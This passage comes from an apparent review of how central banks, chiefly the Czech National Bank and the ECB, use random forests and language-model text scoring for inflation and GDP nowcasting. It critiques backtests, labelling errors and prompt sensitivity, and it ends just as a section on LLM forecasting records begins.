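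The backtest uses an expanding training window that first ends in December 2010, and the test runs to September 2025. The errors below are root mean squared errors (RMSEs) for the monthly inflation rate, in percentage points.

| Months ahead | Random walk | Autoregression | Linear quantile models | Forest, middle of range | Forest, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.731 | 0.669 |
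| 6 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.661 |
| 9 | 1.005 | 0.753 | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
| 12 | 0.874 | 0.765 | 0.659 | 0.707 | 0.662 |

The weighted forest beats its best rival by 5 to 8% at three, six and nine months, and narrowly loses at twelve. Its lead over the benchmarks is statistically significant at the 5% level only at six months. Most of its advantage comes from the weights, and without them it loses to a simple autoregression at three months. On the CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution (lower is better), the forest scores 0.284 at three months against 0.298 for the linear quantile models, and is level with them at twelve.

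These gains are small enough that the details of the test matter. Blaha and colleagues tried three weighting schemes, kept the one with the lowest errors and then compared it with the benchmarks over the same months, which favours the forest. They write that each prediction uses only the information available at the time, but they mention no data vintages. Statistical offices seldom revise consumer prices, but they do revise wages and output, which are among the inputs. Blaha and colleagues also fill in monthly labour costs from quarterly figures, so the value for January may contain information that came out after March. These problems don't show that the results are wrong, but a test on vintages would show how much of the 5 to 8% gain remains.

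The more serious weakness appeared in 2021. Annual inflation should fall outside the forest's 90% band for six months ahead in about one month in ten. It was outside the band for much of the surge of 2021 to 2023, because a forest can't predict values beyond those in its training data. Yet a formal test of the monthly forecasts over the whole period detected no problem with the probabilities. An average over many years can look fine even when the misses are concentrated in the one episode that mattered. Blaha and colleagues argue that the model is now ready for another surge because it has been trained on one. Their evidence is an in-sample analysis, which checks the model on data it has already learned from and is a weaker test than any of the backtests above.

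Michl is one of the paper's four authors and one of the seven members of the board that sets Czech interest rates. On the day the bank released the paper, Michl (2026) said in *Governor's Lecture at MIT* that the method beats traditional linear models and is "not a black box". The accuracy claim holds at three of the four horizons. The claim that it is not a black box relies on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, and the paper calls that breakdown descriptive, not causal.

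The lecture's title calls for policy to be "forever hawkish", meaning that interest rates should stay high for longer. The paper likewise advises caution about cutting rates too quickly. But it also finds that much of the risk of higher inflation comes from fuel prices, which the bank can't control, and concludes that this reduces the need for tight policy, so it doesn't simply support the governor's view. Even so, a rate-setter who helped build a model is badly placed to judge how much weight it deserves.

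The answer depends on who can check the nowcast. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by experts who have the skill, the independence and the standing to get a model changed. The paper names one reviewer, Jakub Moučka, who works at the Czech National Bank. The bank describes its working paper series as internationally refereed, and the acknowledgements list several other economists who commented. Moučka clearly has the skill, having co-written the bank's review of its own past forecasts, *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts* (Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková, 2026). Moučka's independence is less certain because the governor is an author of the paper. There is no sign that Moučka held anything back, but an outsider cannot know how hard the questions were.

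The bank has arranged a better evaluation before. In January 2024 it chose three independent teams to examine its main forecasting framework, and Hinge (2025) reports that it published their reviews that November. The reviewers disagreed about what to do next. One of them, Roman Šustek, recommended keeping the existing core model and upgrading it, although Michl now says that models of that generation failed. An outside team could examine the inflation forest in the same way, with access to the code and freedom to choose the benchmarks.

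### Where simpler models win

Other studies of random forests have mixed results, even within one country. *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021) found that a forest beat the one-step-ahead forecasts of the Czech finance ministry and the central bank. *Prediction of Czech GDP using mixed-frequency machine learning models* (Kotlan, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, found that neither a forest nor a ridge regression could beat the official estimates. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Lasso, a related method, drops some inputs. Some economists count ridge and lasso as machine learning, but both add up weighted inputs as older models do, and an economist can read the weights.

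These penalised regressions are often the forest's strongest competitors. Blaha and colleagues cite a study in which lasso beat a forest for Japanese core inflation during its recent acceleration. In another, on British consumer prices, ridge regression gave steadier forecasts, which the researchers attributed to the forest's flexibility adding noise while inflation was stable. In a third, penalised regressions did better than tree-based models when there were few inputs. Blaha and colleagues also cite studies that favour forests, including one in which a forest beat both lasso and neural networks for American core inflation. These results suggest that forests gain most when there are many inputs and the relations between them change, as in a crisis. Quarterly GDP series are short, so they provide little data for learning such relations.

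Eurostat's *GDP nowcasting for the euro area and member countries* (2025) compared real-time models for the euro area and six of its members on data from 2021 to 2024. Penalised regressions and averages of several models did well. The data cover only sixteen quarters, so this ranking is no more secure than the Czech one. Including six countries adds less evidence than it seems to, because they went through the same energy shock at the same time.

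The most awkward comparison for the Czech forest is with a conventional model from ten years earlier. In the vintage backtest for 2005 to 2012, Rusnák found that the dynamic factor model was about as accurate as the bank's judgemental nowcasts. To find out whether machine learning has added anything, the bank would need to compare the 0.22 and the 0.21 with the factor model's errors for the same quarters, from the same data on the same days.

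## How does the European Central Bank's machine learning inflation model work, and how good has it been?

Since late 2022, ECB staff have used a quantile regression forest to forecast euro area inflation and to judge whether their own projection is more likely to prove too low or too high. It is the best documented case of machine learning in the preparation of interest rate decisions, and the Czech inflation forest follows it. In backtests, the model has been about as accurate as good linear models. It did slightly better on core inflation, which excludes energy and food prices, and worse on headline inflation, which includes them, nine months or more ahead. The live record looks encouraging, but it is short, and most of the published evidence comes from the model's builders.

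### How the forest turns past months into a forecast

An ordinary random forest keeps only the average outcome in each final group, or leaf, of each tree. The method in *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) keeps every outcome instead, so forecasters can estimate a range of likely values.

*Density forecasts of inflation*, a 2023 working paper by Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, applied the method to the euro area. The dataset starts in December 1991 and has 60 monthly indicators, including commodity and producer prices, wages, business and consumer surveys, interest rates and bank lending. The model also uses two past values of inflation. For each past month, the program pairs the indicators with inflation over the next three, six, nine or twelve months, and it grows a separate forest for each horizon.

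Each forest has 500 trees. As in the ECB's GDP forest, the program considers a random third of the inputs at each split and keeps at least ten observations in every leaf.

To make a forecast, the program sends today's data down every tree. In each one they end up in a leaf with some past months that looked similar by that tree's rules. The more often a past month shares a leaf with today, and the fewer other months are in that leaf, the more weight it gets:

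*wᵢ(x) = (1/k) Σₜ 1[month i is in leafₜ(x)] / Nₜ(x)*

Here *x* is today's data, *k* the number of trees, *leafₜ(x)* the leaf that today's data reach in tree *t*, and *Nₜ(x)* the number of past months in it. The bracket equals one if month *i* is in that leaf and zero otherwise. The weights add up to one. The forecast probability that inflation will be *y* or lower is the total weight of the past months that were followed by inflation of *y* or lower:

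*F(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × 1[Yᵢ ≤ y]*

where *Yᵢ* is the inflation that followed month *i*.

A simple example forest has three trees and uses six past months, A to F, with at least two months in each leaf. Today's data fall in the same leaf as C and D in the first tree, B, C, D and E in the second, and D and E in the third.

| Past month | Inflation that followed | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight |
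|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.6% | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |
| C | 2.0% | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/12 |
| D | 2.4% | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| E | 3.0% | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/12 |
| F | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is 2.4%. Adding up the weights from the lowest outcome gives a running total of 8% at 1.6, 33% at 2.0, 75% at 2.4 and 100% at 3.0. The 16th percentile is 2.0%, the first outcome at which the total reaches 16%, and by the same rule the 84th percentile is 3.0%. The forest gives a band of 2.0% to 3.0%, which should contain the outcome about 68% of the time.

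### Why a forest can't go beyond its past

The forecast is a weighted average of the past outcomes in the table's second column, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. If today's data looked far more alarming than month F's did, the trees might put today in a leaf with F, but the forecast still couldn't exceed 5.0%.

The ECB's settings make the limit tighter. By Meinshausen's formula, if every leaf contains at least ten months, no month can carry more than a tenth of the weight. The 84th percentile then can't exceed the second-highest outcome in the training data, and the average can't exceed the mean of the ten highest. A linear model has no such limit. If it estimates that a 10% rise in energy prices adds 0.3 points to inflation, it will add 1.5 points for a 50% rise, which may be inaccurate but is in the right direction.

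The ceiling doesn't fully explain the forest's errors in the recent surge, because Lenza and colleagues report that their linear benchmark struggled too. But it does affect how to read the model's later record. The ECB adopted the forest after headline inflation had reached record levels in the euro area data. Those months are now in the training data, so the ceiling is much higher than it was in 2020. Inflation has since fallen, so the live record doesn't show how the forest performs when inflation exceeds every value in its training data. Staff could watch for the problem by tracking how much of the weight falls on the few most extreme months.

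### What the model does at the ECB

Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) write in an ECB blog post, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, that the forest has been part of the toolkit for preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. Staff have used it to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and to assess the risks around the baseline, the path they consider most likely. They can also trace a forecast back to its inputs, and in 2025 they attributed revisions in the core inflation projections mainly to wages and firms' selling price expectations.

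Staff publish a projection once a quarter but run the forest several times. For the first quarter of 2025, Arce and colleagues show runs from 17 October and 29 November 2024 and 28 January 2025. Only the January run was strictly a nowcast, because the quarter hadn't begun when staff did the other two.

Staff look for risks by checking where their projection falls relative to the forest's band between the 16th and 84th percentiles. In the toy example, a projection of 1.9% would be below the band, and staff would read this as an "upside risk", meaning a considerable chance that inflation will turn out higher than projected. A projection of 2.4% would raise no concern. The gap doesn't show which forecast is right, because staff may know something the model doesn't include, such as a coming change in value added tax that none of the 60 indicators reflects yet.

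The model's output has also reached people who vote on interest rates. The slides *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025) reproduce charts from speeches by Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist and a member of its Governing Council. In October 2024 Lane showed the forest's estimates from five days earlier alongside the September staff projections, a survey of forecasters, and market prices. In March 2025 he used the forest to break down the recent momentum of goods and services inflation.

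The GDP forest is at an earlier stage. Arce and colleagues mention in a footnote that it was recently added to the toolkit for nowcasting GDP, but Eraslan and colleagues, whom they cite, still call it experimental. They tested it on the fourteen quarters from the start of 2022 to mid-2025. Its errors were larger than those of the ECB's main models early on and smaller towards the end of the target quarter, and it did best in 2022. Over a longer period starting in 2017, it was slightly worse than the main models. Eraslan and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the good results are specific to a volatile period.

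### The ECB's case for the forest

Arce and colleagues argue that the standard models for assessing risk typically use only a handful of indicators and may depend on restrictive assumptions. A forest can use many more indicators and find nonlinear relationships. An ECB article on the model gives an economic reason to expect these, which is that firms may change their prices much faster, and by proportionately more, after a large shock than after a small one. A linear model cannot capture this because it assumes that doubling a shock exactly doubles its effect.

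Another argument for the forest is its speed. After the pandemic, the indicators that staff monitor often contradicted one another. Traditional models struggled with these contradictions, Arce and colleagues write, but the forest "helped us to make sense of them" between projection rounds. They expect such tools to play a growing role in forecasting and in informing interest rate decisions. Lenza and colleagues were more modest in 2023, calling the forest "a complement rather than a substitute" for the existing models.

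The backtests support the modest claim better. Lenza and colleagues built their linear benchmark by averaging 500 small models, each with inflation and four randomly chosen indicators. Together, these models use the whole dataset, as the forest does, and on average they were about as accurate. The forest can also capture nonlinear relationships, but Lenza and colleagues concluded that these are mild in euro area inflation. Most of the strongest predictors had a nearly linear relationship with inflation. The clearest exception was a survey of consumers' price expectations. Once the balance of households expecting higher prices passed a threshold, the forecast rose sharply, especially for core inflation.

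### Twenty years of backtests

Lenza and colleagues trained the forest on data up to the start of 2002, made forecasts, then added three months of data and repeated this until December 2022. They compared the forest's middle forecast with the official staff projections and with a random walk that repeats the latest annual inflation rate. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

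| Months ahead | Headline: forest | Headline: staff | Headline: random walk | Core: forest | Core: staff | Core: random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The forest performs well on core inflation up to six months ahead. Staff forecasts of headline inflation were clearly better at three months, and at twelve months the forest was less accurate than a random walk on both headline and core inflation. The twelve-month result matters less because the ECB uses the model mainly for short-term forecasts.

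The forest and the linear benchmark had similar scores on the CRPS, which assesses the whole range of forecasts (lower is better). For core inflation, the forest was level at three months and ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 at longer horizons. For headline inflation a year ahead, it scored 0.93, against 0.88 for the linear benchmark and 0.87 for the ECB's survey of professional forecasters. These scores are averages over two decades, and relative accuracy changed during that time. The linear models were more accurate on headline inflation during and after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and the forest was better in the decade of low inflation that followed. According to Blaha and colleagues, the forest also beat linear quantile models for core inflation in the 2025 journal version of the study, with smaller gains for headline.

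The forest's most impressive results came against the professional forecasters on average headline inflation for the current year. In the last quarter, when much of the year's inflation is already known, its CRPS was 0.08 and theirs was 0.21. But the forest used revised data, while the forecasters had only the data available at the time. The survey result also averages many forecasters' probabilities, so disagreement among them widens the combined range. However, the forecasters could use news that the indicators missed, such as announced tax changes.

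Lenza and colleagues also inferred that the economists' judgement captures some of the same nonlinear effects as the forest, but the evidence doesn't support this well. The forest and the staff projections tended to differ from the linear benchmark in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. However, both gaps are measured from the same linear forecast, so any error in that forecast pushes both gaps the same way. Three forecasts with equally large, unrelated errors would produce a correlation of 0.5 between the gaps.

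The results for France were less favourable. In a later version of *Density forecasts of inflation*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2024) compared the forest's forecasts of French inflation with those of INSEE, the national statistics office, where Moutachaker works. The forest couldn't match INSEE's nowcasts, which include judgement and short-term estimates of prices and activity, and it reacted more slowly to sharp changes.

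### The live record since late 2022

Arce and colleagues write that the forest was useful for spotting risks to the official forecasts as they emerged between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. They cite the journal version of the study, which examined how well it did so in real time, but their post gives no error figures for those nine quarters.

In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, core inflation came in 0.2 percentage points above the staff projection. Both times, the forest's band had been mostly or entirely above the projection, correctly indicating an upside risk. When the projection was closer to the middle of the band, inflation turned out closer to the projection.

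This is a good result for one year, but with only four quarters, a model that flagged two at random would have picked the right pair one time in six. The misses were also ordinary in size, since the staff's typical error for core inflation three months ahead was 0.22 points in the long backtest. The forest has therefore flagged normal forecast errors but has not yet been shown to flag a large one.

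Timing also complicates the comparison. The staff projection for each quarter uses information up to the middle of the period that the chart covers. For the first quarter of 2025, that matches the November run, while the January run had about two more months of information. The later run is useful to a council that meets between projections, but it isn't fair to compare it with the staff's earlier figure, and Arce and colleagues describe the band across all the runs together.

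The two forecasts aren't independent either. Staff have used the forest to help produce the short-term inflation forecast, which feeds into the projection. If they move their projection towards the forest's estimate, the two agree more often and warnings become rarer. A quarter without a warning may then mean only that staff had already taken the forest into account. The forest might be more useful than its record suggests, or its agreement with the staff might partly reflect its own influence on them.

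Lenza and Paredes, who built the model, wrote the blog post with two others, including Óscar Arce, the ECB's director general for economics. They know the model well, but they also chose which runs to show and what to count as a successful warning. An independent reviewer would want to see every run since 2022. The ECB must have at least some of them on file, since the chart for 2025 uses them.

### Outside evidence and a way to keep checking

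Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen and ETH Zürich, tested a related method, the distributional random forest, which also uses past outcomes to produce a full range of forecasts. Their paper, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used about 20 indicators to forecast headline inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The euro area test covers up to 175 monthly forecasts after September 2010, with data to April 2025. At one and three months ahead, a simple model that predicts the next change in inflation from the last change was the most accurate. The forest was competitive only at six and twelve months. In the United States, its root mean squared error was 0.59 at one month, against 0.36 for the simple model, and 1.34 at twelve months, against 1.87.

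This is almost the reverse of the ECB's backtest, in which the forest did best at short horizons. Grob and colleagues think their forest's strength at long horizons probably comes from its longer history of past inflation, whereas the ECB's forest uses only two past values. The ECB's forest also uses three times as many indicators, and the two test periods differ. The study doesn't test the ECB's model, but it suggests that the horizons at which a forest forecasts well depend heavily on how it is set up.

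Grob and colleagues also offer a way to monitor whether a model's probabilities are accurate. Standard tests assume that the analyst has fixed the number of forecasts in advance. An economist who repeats such a test after every new inflation figure, and stops when the result looks bad, will raise too many false alarms. Their method instead works like a series of bets against the model. The economist starts with one unit of money and, after each outcome, multiplies the total by a number that averages at most one if the model's probabilities are right. If they are, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the economist checks. This threshold applies to forecasts one month ahead. Longer forecasts overlap and need a stricter threshold. In practice, the economist uses the first ten outcomes to set up the bets.

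Using this method, Grob and colleagues found that failures came in clusters. Some linear models for the euro area were badly overconfident during the inflation surge after the pandemic. A test on the whole sample can miss such a spell, as one did for the Czech forest. Lenza and colleagues tested the ECB forest's probabilities on two decades at once and found them sound for headline inflation but less so for core. That result doesn't rule out a bad year or two.

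## How are indicators made from text, and how are they checked?

The ECB's inflation forest uses numbers that statistical offices and survey firms have already measured. A bank that wants to use text, such as the remarks firms add to a survey, has to turn it into numbers itself by counting words, training a classifier or asking a language model for a score. Each method makes its own mistakes, which are harder to notice than errors in an official statistic because nobody publishes a corrected figure later. The published cases at the ECB and its partners report some useful checks, but none reports a test of whether the same text still gets the same score a year later.

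### Three ways to score one comment

A toolmaker answering a monthly survey might write, "Orders are falling, but the decline has slowed and we have stopped cutting staff."

The oldest method matches words against a list. Without filler words such as "the" and "we", the comment has seven words. A typical list would mark "falling", "decline", "slowed" and "cutting" as negative and none as positive. The score, the positive share minus the negative share, is (0 − 4)/7 = −0.57. Two of the four negative words describe good news, but the program ignores context. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "deepening" contraction and an "easing" one, which a list can score the same. But anyone can rerun the count and get the same answer.

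A classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled. FinBERT, a widely used one, learned from Reuters financial news and then from about 4,800 labelled sentences. It might give the toolmaker's comment a 45% probability of being negative, 30% neutral and 25% positive. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a score of 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20. A classifier uses the whole sentence, so the second half of the comment counts. Its results depend on the text it learned from. When Fell and colleagues applied FinBERT to the ECB's reports on financial stability, the scores were unusually neutral because central banks write more soberly than journalists.

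A language model can score text from an instruction alone. Suppose a firm reports that its orders are still falling, but more slowly than last month. The model might return −1 if asked to score current activity from −4 to +4, and +1 if asked whether conditions are better than last month. Both scores are correct. The instruction defines what the indicator measures, so an economist who rewrites the prompt may be creating a different indicator under the same name.

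Fell and colleagues compared all three methods on 43 issues of the ECB's reports from 2004 to 2025. The correlations between the resulting series ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. The language model signalled more risk than the other methods before the global financial crisis. The model was instructed to ignore sentences that expressed no judgement about risk, which made its signal clearer, but training on later accounts of the crisis may also have helped it identify the risk.

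### ChatGPT and two pages of commentary

S&P Global surveys about 5,000 euro area firms each month to produce the purchasing managers' index (PMI). The company adds the percentage of firms reporting a rise in output to half the percentage reporting no change, so a value above 50 indicates growth. Each release includes about two pages of commentary. De Bondt and Sun, in *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT* (2025), had GPT-4o score the commentary from −4 (significantly contracting activity) to +4 (significantly expanding) and averaged the monthly scores for each quarter.

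They then asked whether the score could improve two estimates that are hard to beat: the staff projection for the current quarter and Eurostat's first GDP release. The equation is

*growth = benchmark + β × text score*

where growth is the latest official figure, after revisions. Over the 66 quarters from the start of 2008 to mid-2024, *β* was 0.08 for the staff projection and 0.03 for the first release. With a text score of −2, a staff projection of 0.30% would become 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14%. The first of these coefficients was significant only at the 10% level and the second not at all, though the second became clearly significant once de Bondt and Sun left out four extreme quarters. Adding the PMI itself to the equation brought no improvement.

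The out-of-sample test starts in 2016 and uses only earlier years to estimate *β*. With 2023 and 2024 left out, the text score cut the root mean squared error by 8 to 9% relative to the staff projection and by 17 to 18% relative to the first release. The abstract rounds this to "about 20%", which overstates the improvement on the staff projection. When de Bondt and Sun included the last two years, nowcasts using the text score were significantly worse than both benchmarks in one version of the test. In the other version, which estimated *β* on eight years at a time, they improved on the staff projection but not on the first release.

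There is good reason to distrust the results for those two years, because the test compares each nowcast with revised GDP and Eurostat had barely revised the latest quarters. For the second quarter of 2024, the "final" figure was the first release, so the first release had zero error as a benchmark and any adjustment to it could only make it less accurate. But dropping the two years after seeing the result means choosing the sample to fit it. Eurostat should have revised those quarters by now, so repeating the test would be more informative than arguing about the exclusion.

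The in-sample evidence for the 8 to 9% gain over the staff projection is also weak. Only two of the quarter's three PMI releases are out when staff finish, and with two months of scores, *β* was not significant in the ordinary regressions, although some regressions for particular levels of growth did find an effect. De Bondt and Sun write that out-of-sample gains would lack credibility without significant in-sample results, so by their standard the gain is doubtful.

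Their prompt told ChatGPT to clear all earlier context, but this doesn't remove outcomes memorised in training. In *Teaching to the Test*, Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2025) found that some models did worse on Federal Reserve minutes they had not seen in training.

ChatGPT may also be turning a human forecast into a number, because S&P Global's economists write the commentary after seeing the survey results and typically include a view on the coming GDP release. The score could still help a nowcast, especially for services, where official data arrive late, but staff who already read the commentary would count the same opinion twice if they also used the score. The study is a working paper and does not indicate that staff use the score in their projections.

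### Sorting 34 million products

Text can also enter a nowcast through product descriptions. The ECB collects about 4 million online prices a day, which could show price changes weeks before the detailed official figures. To use them, economists must know which part of the consumer basket each product belongs to. The BIS's *Project Spectrum* (2026) describes how the BIS, the Bundesbank and the ECB set out to sort the 34 million products in this dataset into the EU's official categories.

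The team used AI for only one step. An embedding model turned each product description into 3,072 numbers, chosen so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An older type of algorithm then assigned each product to a category. The simplest version found the five most similar products in a hand-labelled set of 30,000 and took a majority vote. For a bottle of organic apple juice, three of the five were fruit juices, one was a jam and one was another food, so the program classified it as a juice. Processing the whole dataset took five days and cost about €1,500. The team estimated that giving GPT-5 each description along with the handbook of categories would have taken more than six months and cost over half a million euros.

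The team tested the methods on another 30,000 hand-labelled products. GPT-5 agreed with the labels 86% of the time, weighted by consumer spending, compared with 80% for a small neural network and 75% for the majority vote. Experts who rechecked 250 of the labels put the human error rate at 8 to 10%, so even a perfect program would have agreed with the labels only about 90% of the time. The products cover about half of the consumer basket by spending and exclude energy, rents, telecommunications and cars.

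The accuracy that the BIS reports for each category is the share of its products that the program files correctly. It leaves out products wrongly added from other categories, which also affect the price index used in an inflation nowcast. For example, a program might sort 100 olive oils and 4,000 other foods. If it files 80 of the olive oils correctly, its accuracy for olive oil is 80%. If it also files 2% of the other foods, or 80 products, as olive oil, half of the products in the category are not olive oil. When olive oil prices rise by 10% and other prices don't change, the category's index rises by only 5%.

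The team found that most errors stay within a broad division such as food, so they should distort headline inflation less than a detailed breakdown. Nobody has yet measured this effect, because the data the team received contained no prices. A comparison with official inflation is a priority for the next phase, and the BIS still lists the project as ongoing. So far, the project has produced a sorting tool and a classified dataset for its partners, so it belongs in the research category despite the word "nowcasting" in its title.

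### How labelling errors bias a coefficient

In an invented example, 1,000 firms each submit one survey comment, and 200 of the comments report falling demand. A program flags 160 of these, misses 40, and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800.

| | Demand truly falling | Demand not falling | Total | Share truly falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 | 66.7% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |

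Suppose also that firms with falling demand go on to produce 5% less than the others. A regression of output on the flag compares the two rows. Each row mixes both kinds of firm, so the estimated gap is too small:

*estimate = −5 × (0.667 − 0.053) = −3.07*

This holds if the program's mistakes are unrelated to output. If they are related, collecting more comments would make the estimate more precise but still wrong.

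A hand-labelled sample can correct the bias. The bank draws 200 of the comments at random, and economists label them without seeing the output figures. The bank then runs the regression twice on these 200, once with the program's labels and once with the human ones. If the results are −3.2 and −5.1, the difference of −1.9 estimates the correction needed, and adding it to the full-sample result of −3.07 gives −4.97. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the two main families of such corrections depend on how researchers draw the labelled sample and need no assumption about how the model errs.

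But the sample has to contain enough mistakes to measure, and a random sample of 200 comments would include only about eight that the program missed. Misses caused all of the bias in the application in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), while false alarms do more harm in the example above. A bank can't know in advance which kind of mistake will matter more, so its economists should read comments from both rows.

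Nowcasts are less exposed to this problem than the example suggests, because a model that uses the monthly share of flagged comments learns a coefficient that compensates for the errors as long as the error rates stay the same. But the error rates may change. When 20% of comments actually report falling demand, the program above flags 24%. If firms start describing weak demand in unfamiliar terms and the program catches only 60% of these comments instead of 80%, the flagged share drops to 20%, and the nowcast rises although the economy has not changed.

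A standard correction from medical testing makes this worse if the bank applies old error rates. With *r* for the share of true cases that the program catches and *f* for the share of other comments that it wrongly flags, the formula is

*true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)*

At first the correction gives the right share, (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. After the change in wording, it gives (0.20 − 0.10)/0.70, or about 14%, as if almost a third of the troubled firms had recovered. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, adds that the correction also fails when errors are concentrated in the items that count most, which in a business survey would be the largest firms.

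Errors that average zero can cause trouble too. ECB economists interview about 70 large companies each quarter and score activity, prices, costs, wages and employment from −2 to +2, in half-point steps. The findings feed into the preparation of interest rate decisions, so this text is much closer to policy than the text in the PMI study. *Using AI to transform the ECB's Corporate Telephone Survey* (Freier, Melemenidis and Morris, 2026) describes tests of a language model that would help with the scoring. On 136 interviews, the differences between its scores and the economists' centred on zero and averaged less than half a point in size.

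That is encouraging, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a model scores one group slightly too high and another too low by the same amount. If the ECB's model scored service companies 0.2 points too high and manufacturers 0.2 too low, the average error would be zero, but the gap between the sectors would be wrong by 0.4. On a scale with steps of 0.5, that could make a weak services sector look stable. Freier and colleagues don't break the differences down by sector.

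### When the same text gets a different score

Some errors come from how a category is defined, before any program runs. In simulations with news about protests, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) showed that an incomplete definition leaves a bias that no correction removes, even when the model applies the definition almost perfectly. The toolmaker's comment raises the same problem. If the guidelines don't specify whether a slower decline is good or bad news, the human labels meant to correct the model will reflect the same ambiguity.

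The source texts can also change. Since late 2018, the ECB's financial stability reports have become shorter, with a larger share of sentences that judge risk. Fell and colleagues attribute part of the shift to editorial choices and note that a new editorial team can also change the style. A tone indicator would show some of this shift as a change in risk. De Bondt and Sun report only minor changes in the structure of the PMI releases since 2008, and this stability is one advantage of such a narrow source.

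Evidence is mixed on how much the wording of a prompt affects results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning moved results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping synonyms moved them by 3. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), agreement between prompts with the same meaning also varied widely. But in *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), scores for 94% of 9,961 survey texts stayed within one point across four combinations of prompt and model. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) found that fifteen rewordings of the prompt barely changed the results for ECB press conferences.

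*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompts and found that scores generally varied more on ambiguous texts, those that human labellers also disagreed about. This matters for nowcasting because business comments are probably most ambiguous around turning points, when some firms are recovering and others aren't. An indicator's scores could therefore stay stable across prompts in ordinary months but be least reliable in the months that interest rate-setters most.

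De Bondt and Sun tried a second prompt that defined activity more broadly, modelled on the question ECB economists put to companies. The new scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the original ones, but their correlation with the PMI was 0.69, compared with 0.85 for the original scores. Over the full sample, the new scores no longer added anything significant to the staff projection.

A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. Many commercial providers don't fully document their updates, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), so a bank may not learn of a change unless a contract or a rule on outside suppliers requires notice. If an update makes the scores half a point higher, the indicator jumps that month and looks like a recovery. The bank could rescore all the old texts with the new model, which would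 make the series consistent but replace the numbers staff had when they made past forecasts. The safest course is to keep both sets of scores, as forecasters do with data vintages. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) uses its released scores as the fixed reference because neither the model nor a fresh run can be relied on to reproduce them.

Models can also become unavailable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve models score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study to detect unannounced changes in behaviour. The check found that one vendor had restricted access to a model partway through, and all 12 requests failed. A bank can avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the model itself.

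### Which checks the published cases report

The most common check is agreement with human labellers, but it is only as good as their labels. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, notes that people tire, change their standards and sometimes hand the job to a language model. Hansen instead has a model write a new text from the label alone and measures how closely it resembles the original. If the label is wrong, the texts should not match. The method includes tests for bias shared by the labelling and writing steps, but it can miss errors that cancel out exactly in both directions, which Hansen considers very unlikely.

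Repeat runs take little effort and show how much of a score is random, but they can't reveal a bias that every run shares. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) splits the source material into separate samples, has the model score each one, and uses one score to correct for noise in the other. This needs no human labels, but it works only if the errors in the samples are unrelated.

The table sets out what the four cases have published.

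| Check | ChatGPT on PMI commentary | Product sorting | Company interviews | ECB financial stability reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labellers | Not reported; compared with the PMI | 75–86% on 30,000 products | Average gap below 0.5 on 136 interviews | Used to choose the model, no figure given |
| Repeat runs | Not reported | Not reported | Five per interview | Not reported |
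| Other prompts | Two | Main method uses no prompt | Tested for summaries | Refined through human review |
| Fixed model version | Model named, no dated version | Models named, no dated version | Model not named | Model not named |
| Re-scoring old texts to detect changes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The product sorters reclassify the whole dataset whenever they add new hand labels, at a cost of about €150, but they reuse the stored embeddings, so this wouldn't expose a change in the embedding model. A check for model changes would be easy to add for the PMI indicator, because its entire history since 2008 is about 200 releases of two pages each. A bank could score all of them again every month and keep the results.

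## Can a language model's forecasting record be trusted?

Some economists use language models to make forecasts as well as to score text. An ordinary backtest is then weak evidence of the model's skill, because much of its training text dates from after the events in the test. A model with no forecasting skill can get excellent results from memorisation. Live tests avoid this problem. In the most thorough one so far, the best of four models from 2025 matched a survey of professional economists overall, but all four did worse on consumer prices. However, live records are short, and vendors replace their models before there is enough data to judge them well.

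### A backtest on years that were already history

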